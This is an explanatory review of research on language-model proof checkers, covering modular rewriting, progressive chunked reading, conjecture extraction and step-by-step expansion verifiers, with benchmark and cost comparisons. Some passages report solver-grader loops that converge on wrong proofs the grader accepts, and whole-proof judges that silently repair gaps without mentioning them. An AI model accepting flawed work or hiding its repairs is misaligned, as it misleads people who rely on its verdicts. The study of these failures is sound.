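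With GPT-5.4 mini, the modular procedure found more of the known errors than the judge at every number of runs, raised fewer objections that matched no known error, and found all the known errors in a larger share of papers. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several unmatched objections per paper.

The team also compared three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the 35-paper subset. The modular procedure beat the judge with the nano, mini and full models, although the team ran the full model without the repair loop for translations to save money. The format may therefore help better models too, at least within this family.

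### Proofs with referee reports

An error's location does not show whether a checker understood what was wrong, so the team made a second test set, FirstProofGradingBench, using referee reports from First Proof's second batch. Mohammed Abouzaid, a First Proof organizer, also co-wrote the paper on the pseudo-formal method.

The team started with the 39 solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues had sent to referees and discarded all those from one AI system, because each contained many errors. It then kept only the solutions that the referees agreed either needed major revisions or were essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' overlapping complaints into 24 distinct errors, each with a description and an exact quotation from the solution.

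One of these errors is an incorrect and imprecise definition in a proof about von Neumann algebras. Another is in a proof about matroids, which are structures that generalize linear independence. The solver claimed that a certain operation reverses a relation but gave no calculation or argument to support the claim.

Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search and strict instructions on citations and counterexamples. Both first checked whether the solver had proved the problem as posed or only a weaker version. The team blocked GitHub and the First Proof website, and reviewed the list of sites the model visited to make sure it had not found the referee reports.

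| Method, one run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof judge | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Modular procedure | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The modular procedure's recall rose to 0.71 with more runs, while the judge's barely changed. To save money, the team rewrote each proof once and repeated only the later stages, so the extra runs could not correct a bad rewrite.

The difference in a single run is about three errors out of 24. If the procedure found 16 of the 24, a standard 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 47% to 82%. The scoring is also uncertain. GPT-5.5 matched objections to referee complaints, and when the researchers checked eight of the matches it had credited to the modular procedure, they agreed with six. They do not report a similar check for the judge, so it is unclear whether these mistakes favor one method.

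The test set contains only three correct proofs, too few to measure how often either method rejects sound work. It also leaves out solutions that needed only minor revisions and those on which the referees disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of errors as complete. That is more reasonable here than for the arXiv papers, but experts do miss things, as Huang and colleagues found when they reviewed the IMO-GradingBench marks.

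### Does the rewriting help, or the many small calls?

The modular procedure differs from a whole-proof judge in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, the team repeated the Hard2Verify experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, removing one component at a time. None of the reduced versions matched the full procedure.

| Version | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No faithfulness check | The model accepts any rewrite that a program can parse | Slightly worse than the full procedure, about a quarter cheaper |
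| No module checks | One call judges the solution with the rewrite beside it | Better than the whole-proof judge |
| No calibrator | Every objection from the module checks counts | Worse than the whole-proof judge |
| No rewrite, full solution visible | One call per original step | Higher precision but much lower recall |
| No rewrite, single step visible | One call per original step, with only the problem statement for context | Lower precision and lower recall than with the full solution visible |

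Using many small calls does not by itself improve recall. Checking each original step with the full solution in view takes 9.3 calls per proof, close to the 9.9 used for module checks. But this method needed six runs, or about 56 calls per proof, to reach the recall that the whole-proof judge achieved with one call.

The rewrite helps even if the model does not check it piece by piece. A single call that received both the original steps and the rewrite beat the ordinary judge throughout. Stating the premises and dependencies probably makes errors easier to see. But rewriting the proof also makes the model work through it once more, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the format. A control in which the model paraphrased the proof without dividing it would help separate them.

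The calibrator matters most. The version without it used the same objections as the full procedure and still did worse than the judge. Part of the reason may be that Pandit and colleagues also count a step as incorrect if it relies on an earlier mistake. A module checker assumes that earlier results are correct, so it should pass a valid argument from a false lemma. The full calibrator is told to mark such later steps incorrect. Without this instruction, the procedure probably misses many inherited errors, even when it has found their source.

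Neither the whole-proof judge nor the versions that checked the original steps one by one had a calibrator. A second call that reviewed the judge's objections might bring its results closer to those of the complete procedure. The experiments support the complete procedure over a single judge and show that the rewrite is useful in itself, but they do not show how much of the advantage would remain if every method had a calibrator.

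### Bad translations and errors between modules

Rewriting a proof into modules can damage a sound argument or repair a flawed one, and the second is more dangerous. If the rewrite damages a sound argument, the module checker raises an objection, and the calibrator can find the missing reasoning in the original and drop the objection. If the rewrite repairs a flawed argument, the checker finds nothing wrong. On olympiad proofs and published papers, the calibrator may still notice the original error. On the First Proof solutions, it isn't allowed to add errors, so the flaw goes unreported unless the faithfulness checks catch the change.

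The team does not report how often translation fixed or damaged a proof. Its table for Hard2Verify lists 1,600 rewriting calls for 1,600 runs, so either the faithfulness check rejected almost no rewrites or the table omits repeated attempts. The first possibility would help explain why removing the check had little effect.

Translation into Lean raises the same problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which covers a project to formalize a large reference work on mathematical functions, warns that no single check establishes that a translation is faithful. In one of its checks, an agent translates the Lean statement back into plain English without seeing the comments in the code. Using separate agents prevents one agent from noticing a discrepancy and ignoring it. Barkallah and colleagues also use separate calls, but they all go to the same model, which may misread a passage in the same way each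 time.

Some errors do not belong to any one module. Two modules may use the same symbol for different things, or a proof may divide into cases that are each correct but do not cover everything. The format assigns many of these errors to the check of a particular module. Checking the parent module should reveal a missing case, and a module that uses a lemma has to satisfy the lemma's conditions. Remarks between numbered results are harder to handle, because the translator may attach them to the wrong module or drop them. For published papers, the calibrator is therefore explicitly allowed to report errors in unlabeled passages and errors that span several modules.

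A checker can also repair gaps in a proof. On the First Proof solutions, the module checker had to try to fill a gap before reporting it, and to object only if the repair needed a substantial new idea or result. Naik and colleagues had found that whole-proof judges made such repairs without mentioning them, so the module checker had to write down what it filled in and why, which let a reviewer examine the repair.

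### What it costs

The modular procedure costs roughly nine to ten times as much per run as a whole-proof judge. These figures come from eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini at the prices Barkallah and colleagues paid.

| Test set | Whole-proof judge | Modular procedure | Modular procedure, per proof or paper per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, 200 proofs | $30.07 | $264.24 | $0.17 |
| ArxivMathGradingBench, 100 papers | $75.60 | $772.17 | $0.97 |

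On Hard2Verify, the cost is spread across the stages: $92 for the module checks, $70 for the faithfulness checks, $66 for the rewriting and $36 for the calibrator. The calibrator is the cheapest stage and the most necessary. The faithfulness checks account for about a quarter of the cost and bring only a small gain, and the team lets users decide whether to pay for them.

Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of runs favors the modular one, because a modular run costs more than eight times as much as a run of the judge. One modular run costs about $33 on Hard2Verify and about $97 on the arXiv papers. The team replies that extra runs do not give the judge the same combination of precision and recall. The First Proof results support this, since the judge's recall there stayed almost flat however often it ran. An author about to submit a paper could run the modular check on it eight times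 for less than $8.

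## Checking parts of a proof without rewriting it

About half the cost of the modular procedure on Hard2Verify came from rewriting the proofs and comparing the new versions with the originals. Two other methods avoid most of that work. Huang and colleagues cut the original text into pieces by length and check each piece. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pick out claims that a proof needs but does not establish, and try to prove or refute each one separately.

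### Dividing a proof by length

Huang and colleagues compare repeated readings of the whole proof, combined by pessimistic aggregation, with two methods that direct the model to particular passages. In chunked reading, a program cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines, and the model checks each chunk once. Small chunks help to expose subtle errors but waste calls on proofs whose errors are obvious. Progressive reading therefore starts with the whole proof and moves to smaller pieces:

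1. The model reads the whole proof. If it finds a serious error, the program rejects the proof and stops.
2. Otherwise the program cuts the proof in half, and the model checks each half in a separate call.
3. If both halves pass, the program cuts each of them in half again. It continues until it has completed n levels or until another cut would leave pieces shorter than k lines.
4. If no call has found an error, the program accepts the proof.

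With n levels there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 calls. The team mostly used n = 3 and k = 6, so the maximum was seven. A sound 40-line proof takes all seven: one for the whole proof, two for halves of 20 lines and four for quarters of 10. A sound 20-line proof takes three, because its quarters would have five lines, fewer than k. Chunked reading with k = 6 would take seven calls for the longer proof and four for the shorter.

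Stopping early saves calls on flawed proofs. Suppose a judge reads 100 proofs of 40 lines each, 50 of them flawed, and raises no false alarms. It catches 30 of the flawed proofs on the first reading and 8 more when it checks the halves.

| Level | Proofs left | Calls per proof | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Halves | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Quarters | 62 | 4 | 248 |

That makes 488 calls instead of 700. A sound proof always takes all seven calls, so the saving is largest when most proofs are unsound.

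For each piece, the model receives the problem, the complete proof and the piece itself, and is told to check only that piece. It can therefore look up a definition given at the start of the proof. But its input is longer than an ordinary judge's, and it still sees any persuasive text around a bad step. Chunking focuses the model's attention on the step but, unlike a module check, doesn't isolate it.

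### Accuracy and cost

On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, progressive reading raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 score from 0.780 to 0.849. The model accepted fewer of the sound proofs (85.7%, down from 92.3%) but rejected more of the flawed ones (84.2%, up from about 68%, a figure inferred from the original F1 score and acceptance rate). This roughly halved false acceptances and nearly doubled false rejections. Results on all 1,000 proofs were similar.

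The team also measured the cost per proof.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One reading | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve readings | 0.87 | 7.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to seven calls | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One reading | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Twelve readings | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to seven calls | 0.79 | 0.49 |

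For GPT-5-mini, progressive reading gives most of the benefit of twelve readings at a fifth of the price. The saving matters to someone filtering thousands of proofs, but someone checking a single important proof may as well pay seven cents for all twelve readings.

These gains seem to conflict with an experiment by Barkallah and colleagues, in which checking the original steps one at a time, with the full solution visible, found far fewer errors than judging the whole proof at once. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this. Barkallah and colleagues scored individual steps, including those with inherited errors, while Huang and colleagues scored verdicts on whole proofs, where one objection is enough to reject a proof. Progressive reading also starts with an ordinary reading of the whole proof, so the later calls can only add to the errors found in that reading.

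### Rejections that the graders should have made

Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that had earned full marks but were rejected under progressive reading, and found that some of the extra false rejections were not due to checker errors. The review covered GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose results were discussed earlier, and two other models.

| Model | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
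|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

GPT-5-mini rejected about 14% of the proofs that had received full marks. If the 20 cases in the table are typical, its objections were baseless for only about 3% of all the proofs with full marks.

One of the missed errors is in a proof that the human graders gave 7 out of 7. The problem concerns perfect powers, numbers such as 8 = 2³ or 36 = 6². The solver's proof includes the claim that, beyond some point, no perfect power lies strictly between two consecutive squares. The argument for this claim bounds the number of whole numbers in an interval by the interval's length and lets the length shrink to zero. This bound fails because an interval shorter than 1 can still contain a whole number, as the interval from 1.9 to 2.1 contains 2. The claim is also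 false, since every cube that is not a square lies between two consecutive squares, as 27 lies between 25 and 36.

In another problem, the solver had to find all functions that satisfy an equation. It listed five correct ones, but in the last two cases it assumed the form of the function and never ruled out others. GPT-5 found this gap while checking a chunk.

When a proof has only minor errors, the verdict depends heavily on how strict the checker is. GPT-5-mini marked one proof as fatally flawed because a formula did not match its definition. Changing a constant in that definition from −1 to 3 fixes the whole proof. The model's instructions were to pass proofs with small, easily fixed errors, so it should not have rejected this one, even though the error was real.

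The method's developers did the review themselves, and they looked only at proofs that the checker had rejected but the graders had given full marks. They did not look for proofs the graders had marked too harshly, or for errors that both the graders and the checker had missed. Their review is therefore not enough to calculate a corrected score for the checker.

Other work confirms that experts often disagree about marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark each one from 0 to 7. The two gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85%. On research-level questions, *IMProofBench* (2025) reports that marks agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons, even though its scale has only four marks. With the usual yes-or-no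 labels, a disagreement between 6 and 7 is enough to reverse the verdict.

### When the solver and the grader agree on a wrong proof

Huang and colleagues distrusted the labels, so they also tested how well their checkers help a model solve problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a proof, a checker looked for errors, and the model revised the proof until the checker accepted it. On the 2025 IMO, the model scored 13 points out of 42 without a checker, 17 with a checker that read the whole proof twelve times per check, and 22 with progressive reading at four levels. Progressive reading also used a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve readings. Each score comes from a single attempt, and four of the five points between the two checkers come from Problem 1, so the difference could be luck.

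A loop like this can also make a wrong proof harder to detect. In each round, the solver removes the flaws that the grader finds, but the ones it misses remain. The solver is unlikely to catch them either, since the same model usually plays both roles. Dang and colleagues call the result a cognitive well, meaning a wrong solution that the solver and the grader both rate as basically correct. They contrast it with a cognitive plateau, where the grader keeps finding faults that the solver cannot fix, so the low marks at least show that something is wrong.

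A pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang accepts a solution only after it passes five checks in a row. Luong and colleagues ran the pipeline on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 problems up to the hardest IMO level. For 28 of the problems, it returned a solution that had passed all five checks. Human experts gave these solutions 24.8% of the available points.

When Dang and colleagues ran the same pipeline once, the failure looked much rarer. The pipeline returned 15 solutions, and an automatic grader with access to reference solutions gave full marks to 14. Dang and colleagues suggest that this grader misses some wrong solutions that experts catch, so it is uncertain how often the loop ends in a well.

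In the one failure from that run, the problem was to find every function satisfying an equation. The solver proved that 1/x is the only solution that never takes the same value twice, but its answer included a statement that it could not rule out other kinds of solution and was therefore incomplete. The grader had passed this answer five times in a row, and passed it in 6 of 20 further checks. After Dang and colleagues deleted the statement, the grader passed the answer in none of 20 checks. They conclude that the statement led the grader to check whether the partial results were true and to ignore the original question.

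At a pass rate of 6 in 20, five independent checks would all pass only about once in 400 tries. But a pipeline that revises and restarts until something passes has many chances to produce a text that the grader wrongly accepts. Luong and colleagues allowed up to 100 parallel runs per problem, each with up to 30 rounds.

A separate check could catch partial solutions like this one. *QED* (2026) describes a system whose verifier compares the original problem, word by word, with the claim the proof actually establishes. The verifier checks individual steps only after this comparison and several others succeed.

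Grading a proof with a different model from the one that wrote it might also help, though the evidence is thin. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, a grader built on OpenAI's o3 made errors on 28.9% of the solutions o3 had written, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of those from two other solvers. Its marks were too high about as often as too low, so the higher error rate does not show that it favored o3's solutions.

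### Turning gaps into conjectures

Dang and colleagues try to escape the well by taking the doubtful claim out of the proof that makes it look plausible. Their pipeline uses one model for nearly every role:

1. Four solvers attempt the problem, and separate calls grade the attempts. If one attempt scores 7 out of 7 in three independent gradings, the pipeline returns it.
2. Otherwise the model takes the two best attempts, identifies their gaps and writes a new draft that fills the gaps with explicit conjectures, normally at most three. The draft has to be a complete proof if the conjectures are true.
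3. The model writes down the negation of each conjecture. Both statements must repeat every definition they use, because the next solvers will see neither the problem nor the draft.
4. Some solvers try to prove the conjecture while others try to prove its negation, and graders mark the results. If exactly one of the two passes, the pipeline stores it as a lemma. If both pass or neither does, the conjecture stays unresolved.
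5. Three new solvers receive the stored lemmas and the best earlier attempts, and a fourth starts from scratch. The pipeline can repeat steps 2 to 5 up to three times.

In the earlier proof that 24 divides n³ − 4n for every even n, the conjecture would be "every whole number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24". Its negation is "some whole number is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24", which a solver can prove in one line by giving 12 as an example. This disproof would show the next solvers that they need a different argument.

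Trying to prove the negation makes the result more informative. If a solver fails to prove a conjecture, the conjecture may be false or just hard. A proof of the negation shows that it is false and gives the solvers a reason to abandon an approach. Trying to prove both statements also provides some protection against bad grading, because if the grader passes proofs of both, at least one of the proofs must be wrong.

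Any solver that uses one of the pipeline's lemmas has to prove that lemma again from scratch. This is sensible, because the same kind of grader that can accept a wrong solution also marks the proofs of the conjectures. The required mark is also unclear, since the published pseudocode requires 7 out of 7 but the description of one experiment gives the pipeline's threshold as 5.

Some conjectures reveal the main idea of a solution. The statement of one geometry problem includes the lines LU and LV. The pipeline conjectured that L, U and V lie on a single line and proved it with a standard theorem. LU and LV are therefore the same line, which made the rest of the problem much simpler.

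Extraction still involves some rewriting, since step 2 produces a new draft. Unlike the modular procedure, the pipeline does not check that this draft is faithful to the earlier attempts. This does little harm when the aim is to solve the problem, but it matters more when the aim is to judge a particular proof, because a refuted conjecture may come from the draft and not from the original.

### Results on olympiad problems

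With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pipeline scored 87.6% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, at an average cost of about $9 per problem. Dang and colleagues estimate that Huang and Yang's pipeline costs around $370 per problem in practice. A DeepSeek system that scored 61.9% has a budget of more than $3,000 per problem.

Claude 4.6 Opus also improved, from 23.8% with a single call to 85.7% with the pipeline, as did the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, from 15.2% to 66.7%. The pipeline as a whole therefore works with several models, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of extraction, because the pipeline also makes far more calls than the single attempt.

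Most of the scores come from the automatic grader that Luong and colleagues built. Its average marks for different models follow the experts' averages closely, with a correlation of 0.93 on the advanced problems, but it is less reliable on individual solutions. When Dang and colleagues tested it on IMO-GradingBench, it gave 6 or 7 points to 32% of the solutions that humans had given 5 or fewer. Human experts graded one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores were consistent with the automatic ones. Dang and colleagues mention no such check for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 87.6% needs some caution.

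The pipeline's internal grader is much stricter. It passed 17% of the solutions that humans gave 5 points or fewer, but rejected 26% of those that humans gave 6 or 7. A more lenient version, which was also given three earlier attempts at the problem, agreed more closely with the human marks, but the pipeline did worse with it. A false acceptance in a solving loop can end the search with a wrong answer, whereas a false rejection leads to another round of work. A team choosing a grader for such a loop should therefore consider its false acceptances before its overall agreement with human marks.

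### How much of the gain comes from extraction

The best evidence for extraction is a comparison that accounts for token use. Dang and colleagues removed the conjecture stage from the Gemini 2.5 Pro version and let the remaining solvers and graders use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full pipeline used on its hardest problem. The reduced version scored 34.3%, compared with 55% for the full pipeline.

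This 21-point difference is probably too large to be chance. Ten runs of the pipeline with the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash gave a 95% confidence interval of 49.1% to 56.1% for the average score, which implies a standard deviation of about five points between single runs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro varies by a similar amount, chance would rarely produce a difference this large.

However, the comparison removes several steps together, including stating the gap precisely, attempting it separately, trying the negation and passing the results on to later solvers. Dang and colleagues tested only the separate attempt individually. They took 73 conjectures from a run with Gemini 3 Flash and had the model attempt each one in two ways, first given only the conjecture and then given the original problem and two earlier solution attempts as well. Given only the conjecture, it settled 30, meaning that a proof of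 the conjecture or of its negation passed the grader. With the extra material, it settled 25.

The model settled 30 conjectures when it saw them alone, but it failed to settle 20 of these when it also saw the extra material. Dang and colleagues emphasize this loss, but their totals imply that the model settled 15 other conjectures only with the extra material. A split of 20 to 15 could easily arise by chance. The experiment also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so even a real effect might come from longer inputs rather than misleading ones. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the surrounding proof misleads the model.

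There is also no evidence that many rounds of extraction are necessary. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, the pipeline scored 52.4% with one round, 58.1% with three and 47.6% with six. The scores show no clear trend, given the variation between runs.

Dang and colleagues also plotted how scores changed over time on individual problems. On one problem, the version without conjectures got stuck on a completely wrong solution that its own grader had given 6 out of 7. That version ended with 0 points on six problems where the full pipeline scored 7. But the team had chosen problems that the full pipeline had already solved, so the matched comparison on all 30 problems is fairer.

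### What each method can miss

Cutting a proof by length can split an argument in the middle. In the example about 24, a cut might fall between "divisible by 4 and by 6" and "so divisible by 24". The first piece then contains only true statements, and the model checking the second piece has to look back for the reason and test whether it is sufficient, although it is instructed to check only that piece. Huang and colleagues do not compare cuts by line count with cuts at the ends of lemmas or paragraphs, so it is unclear how much cutting by length reduces accuracy.

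Some errors don't appear in any single piece of a proof. A case may be missing, or every passage may be correct but the proof may establish a weaker statement than the one claimed. The model has the best chance of catching these errors when it reads the whole proof, which progressive reading does only once, at the start, while twelve whole readings give it twelve chances. For proofs that depend on long lists of cases, a few extra whole readings probably help more than dividing the pieces again.

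Extraction works well on a false intermediate claim, because a person can easily check a counterexample such as 12. But a conjecture may be true without being what the proof needs. If the model had written "every whole number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 12", a solver would prove it at once, and the original proof would still fail. Step 2 guards against this by requiring a draft that is complete if the conjectures hold. However, a language model decides whether the draft meets that requirement, and it can be wrong about this, as it can about any other proof.

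Extraction also starts only if the grader gives a solution less than full marks. It can help with a solution stuck at 6 out of 7, but a wrong solution that scores 7 three times leaves the pipeline before anyone examines its claims separately. Even when extraction runs, many conjectures remain open. In the experiment with 73 conjectures, the model worked on each one in isolation and left 43 unresolved.

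## Making the verifier write out each step and its sources

Dang and colleagues' pipeline leaves a conjecture unresolved if no solver can settle it, and continues. Sun treats an unsettled claim as a reason to reject the whole proof. Sun's verifier, an agent running GPT-5.4, looks for mistakes indirectly, by trying to expand each step into a more detailed argument that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It treats any step it cannot expand as suspect.

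A model that only has to mark a step right or wrong can do so from a general impression. If it has to write the step out, it must state the fact the step depends on. In the earlier faulty proof about 24, for example, it would have to write out the false rule about 4 and 6.

Barkallah and colleagues don't allow their translating model to add missing justifications, but Sun's agent has to supply them. Sun's agent copies the original sentence word for word at the top of a file and writes the expansion underneath, so a reader can compare the two.

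### Three lists for each step

For every step, the agent sorts the statements it needs into three lists:

- **Local context (Γ)** holds assumptions, definitions and earlier results from the proof itself that still apply at this step. Some are implicit, such as the fact that a letter stands for a whole number.
- **Outside knowledge (Σ)** holds nontrivial statements from the literature or from the common knowledge of the field. For each one, the agent writes the exact statement it uses, a proof or precise source, and a note on why the statement applies here.
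- **Background (T)** holds trivial facts and rules, such as arithmetic and elementary logic.

A step with conclusion *a* is valid if every listed statement is correct and the lists together imply *a*:

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T *a*

The symbol ⊢ stands for rigorous but informal reasoning that no program checks. The lists should contain only what the step needs, not everything that is true at that point.

The first two rows below come from Sun's breakdown of the standard proof that √2 is irrational. The third applies the same scheme to the faulty proof about 24.

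| Step | Local context | Outside knowledge | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² is even, so a is even | a² is even; a is a whole number | If n² is even, then n is even | None |
| 2b² = a² and a = 2k, so 2b² = 4k² | 2b² = a²; a = 2k | None | Substitution, arithmetic |
| n³ − 4n is divisible by 4 and by 6, so by 24 | n³ − 4n is divisible by 4 and by 6 | A number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24 | None |

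In the third row, the conclusion follows from the lists, but the step fails because the outside statement is false. The boundary between outside knowledge and background is adjustable, and its placement matters. If the agent filed the rule about 24 under background, as a routine fact about divisibility, it would not have to give a source for it.

Research-level proofs can fail in the same way. Versions A and B of Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, attempted Problem 7 of First Proof's first batch. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) judged version A's solution, 7A, critically flawed. The solution relies on a rule about the Euler characteristic, which for a surface made of flat pieces is corners minus edges plus faces. For a cube's surface, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Gluing every point of that surface to the opposite point halves all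 three numbers and gives 4 − 6 + 3 = 1.

The solver applied this halving rule to spaces built from infinitely many pieces, where the definition is more abstract and the rule can fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, describes a counterexample in the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published with the solutions. The counterexample is an infinite space with Euler characteristic 1 both before and after such a gluing. In Sun's breakdown of the step, the local context meets all the rule's stated conditions and the deduction is sound. The only error is the rule itself, which is listed as outside knowledge, so the agent has to find support for it.

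### How a step changes status

The agent first divides the proof into small steps, and every sentence with mathematical content must appear in at least one of them. Each step starts as open, and the agent can then change its status.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open to verified | The expansion is complete, and every outside statement has a proof or a precise source |
| Open to flawed | The agent can name a specific fault, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions do not hold |
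| Flawed to open | On a second look, the fault turns out to be mistaken or to concern only the wording |
| Open to several open steps | The step contains more than one substantial inference |

Failing to prove a difficult theorem is not a fault in this sense, so the step stays open. The agent also keeps a ledger of outside statements and the support for each. A step that uses an unsupported statement is only conditionally closed, and the agent is not allowed to mark it verified.

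The agent accepts the proof when every step is verified. If the text contains several complete proofs, only one needs to be verified. The agent rejects the proof when it confirms a flaw. It also rejects the proof, even if it has found no flaw, when it has resumed work five times in a row without verifying or splitting a step.

Sun describes a run on version B's solution to Problem 7 (7B) in which these rules worked well. The agent split one overloaded step and found that most of the open steps depended on the same two missing outside results. It then marked a step as flawed because a formula seemed to contradict a published theorem. On the second look, it noticed that the theorem concerned a different construction and reopened the step. It found a source for one of the missing results and assembled a four-stage argument for the other. The remaining steps then followed without new ideas.

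The four-stage argument shows how hard it is to separate elaboration from repair. The instructions forbid the agent from replacing the original inference with a different proof, but the agent decides whether it has done so. Barkallah and colleagues use a separate model call for that check.

The agent takes a second look at steps it has marked flawed, but is not required to do the same for steps it has marked verified. Sun lists this as a limitation and proposes a further pass that would look for errors in the verified steps. No program checks that the agent has filled in the lists properly. Sun shares de Bruijn's aim of making informal proofs more exact but does not want a strict language, and argues that trying to write out the details is enough to expose errors.

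### The test on 21 proofs

Sun tested the agent on 21 solutions to problems from First Proof's first batch. Of the 11 sound solutions, nine came from Aletheia and two from OpenAI. Of the ten flawed ones, eight came from the First Proof organizers' trials of commercial models, and the other two were 7A and OpenAI's solution to Problem 2. In one solution to Problem 8 from those trials, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, the model chose non-overlapping regions around the edges and corners of a surface, but such regions must overlap because every edge ends at a corner.

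The test compared Sun's agent with three other methods, all using GPT-5.4. The first was an ordinary whole-proof judge. The second read the whole proof inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with instructions to check it strictly, sentence by sentence. The third split the proof into sentences and analyzed each one in free prose, with the same three states and second look as Sun's agent but no lists or ledger. A method got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

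| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Flawed proofs accepted | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof judge | 8.33 | 2.67 | 7.67 | 2.33 | 16 |
| Whole-proof judge in Codex | 7.33 | 3.67 | 8 | 2 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

Sun writes that the agent significantly outperformed all the baselines, but it made as many errors in total as sentence-by-sentence checking. It accepted one fewer flawed proof and rejected one more sound proof. This helps someone who wants to publish whatever passes, but it makes more work for someone who has to reread every rejected proof.

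The sentence-by-sentence method shares most of the agent's procedure and tied with it, so the three lists and the ledger did not raise overall accuracy here. Working through small steps, and keeping each one open until the model could close it, raised the total from about 16 to 18 without them. The two stepwise methods probably also used much more computation on each proof, which may account for some of the gain.

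Barkallah and colleagues got poor results from checking the original steps one at a time, perhaps partly because their checker made one call per step and could object only if it found an error. In Sun's version of sentence-by-sentence checking, the model can return to a difficult step and search the web, and the proof fails if even one step remains unverified.

### How much so small a test supports

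The agent seems to do better than sentence-by-sentence checking on flawed proofs only because of one proof, 7A. Sun reports that all three baselines repeatedly accepted 7A, and the sentence-by-sentence method accepted only one flawed proof per run.

To examine 7A further, Sun cut it down to the first of its two arguments, added a missing assumption about the group, and ran the agent on it ten times. The agent rejected the proof nine times and accepted it once, after marking the bad step as verified without checking it carefully. Some of the rejections were also unsound. The proof's rule about Euler characteristics is false, but in those cases the agent objected that the rule contradicted earlier statements in the proof. The solver was arguing by contradiction, so it was trying to reach such a conflict.

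Ten flawed proofs are also too few to show that the verifier rarely accepts flawed proofs. A verifier that accepts one flawed proof in four would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. The agent gave the same verdicts in all three runs, which shows that it is fairly consistent but adds no new proofs to the sample.

The labels are not entirely certain. Feng and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. Only five of seven experts thought version B's solution to Problem 8 met that standard. The other two wanted more detail at the point where the solver extends a construction from the corners of a surface to its edges. Sun's agent, whose task is to demand detail, accepted this proof. If it counts as flawed, the agent's total falls to 17, and any baseline that rejected it for the right reason gains a point. OpenAI initially believed that its solution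 to Problem 2, one of the flawed proofs, was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

The test is harder to interpret because Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply told to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Google's model had learned from First Proof material on the internet, and does not conclude that one prompt is better than the agent. The official solutions and comments have been public since February 2026.

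Leakage is plausible, but it could have helped GPT-5.4 as well. Sun discarded and repeated any run whose logs mentioned First Proof, but logs only record what a model looked up, not what was in its training data. Gemini may also just be better at this task, or the wording of the prompt may suit it. Testing both models on unpublished proofs with the same prompt would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the 21 proofs show that the agent can catch errors that a whole-proof judge misses, but not that it is the best way to catch them.

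### When a custom of the field looks like an error

The three sound proofs the agent rejected all rely on something specialists take for granted. Two of them are Aletheia's solutions to Problem 10, which asks for a fast way to solve a large system of linear equations built from a matrix K. The entries of K measure how similar pairs of points are, so each diagonal entry compares a point with itself. The problem specifies only that K is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀKx ≥ 0 for every vector x.

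Version B's solution, which Feng and colleagues reproduce, speeds up the calculation by dividing by the diagonal entries of the system's matrix. In the simplest case that matrix is KEK + λK, where λ is a positive constant and E is a diagonal matrix with entries e₁ and e₂, neither of them negative. Here is a choice of K for which the division fails:

```
K  =  | 1  0 |        KEK + λK  =  | e₁ + λ   0 |
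      | 0  0 |                     |   0      0 |
```

This K is positive semidefinite, because xᵀKx = x₁². But the second diagonal entry of the system's matrix is zero, so the method divides by zero.

The step needs the statement "every diagonal entry of K is positive". This is not in the local context, because K is only assumed to be positive semidefinite. The agent also can't cite it from outside knowledge as a general fact about such matrices, because the example disproves it. The agent could therefore identify a specific fault, and it marked the step as flawed.

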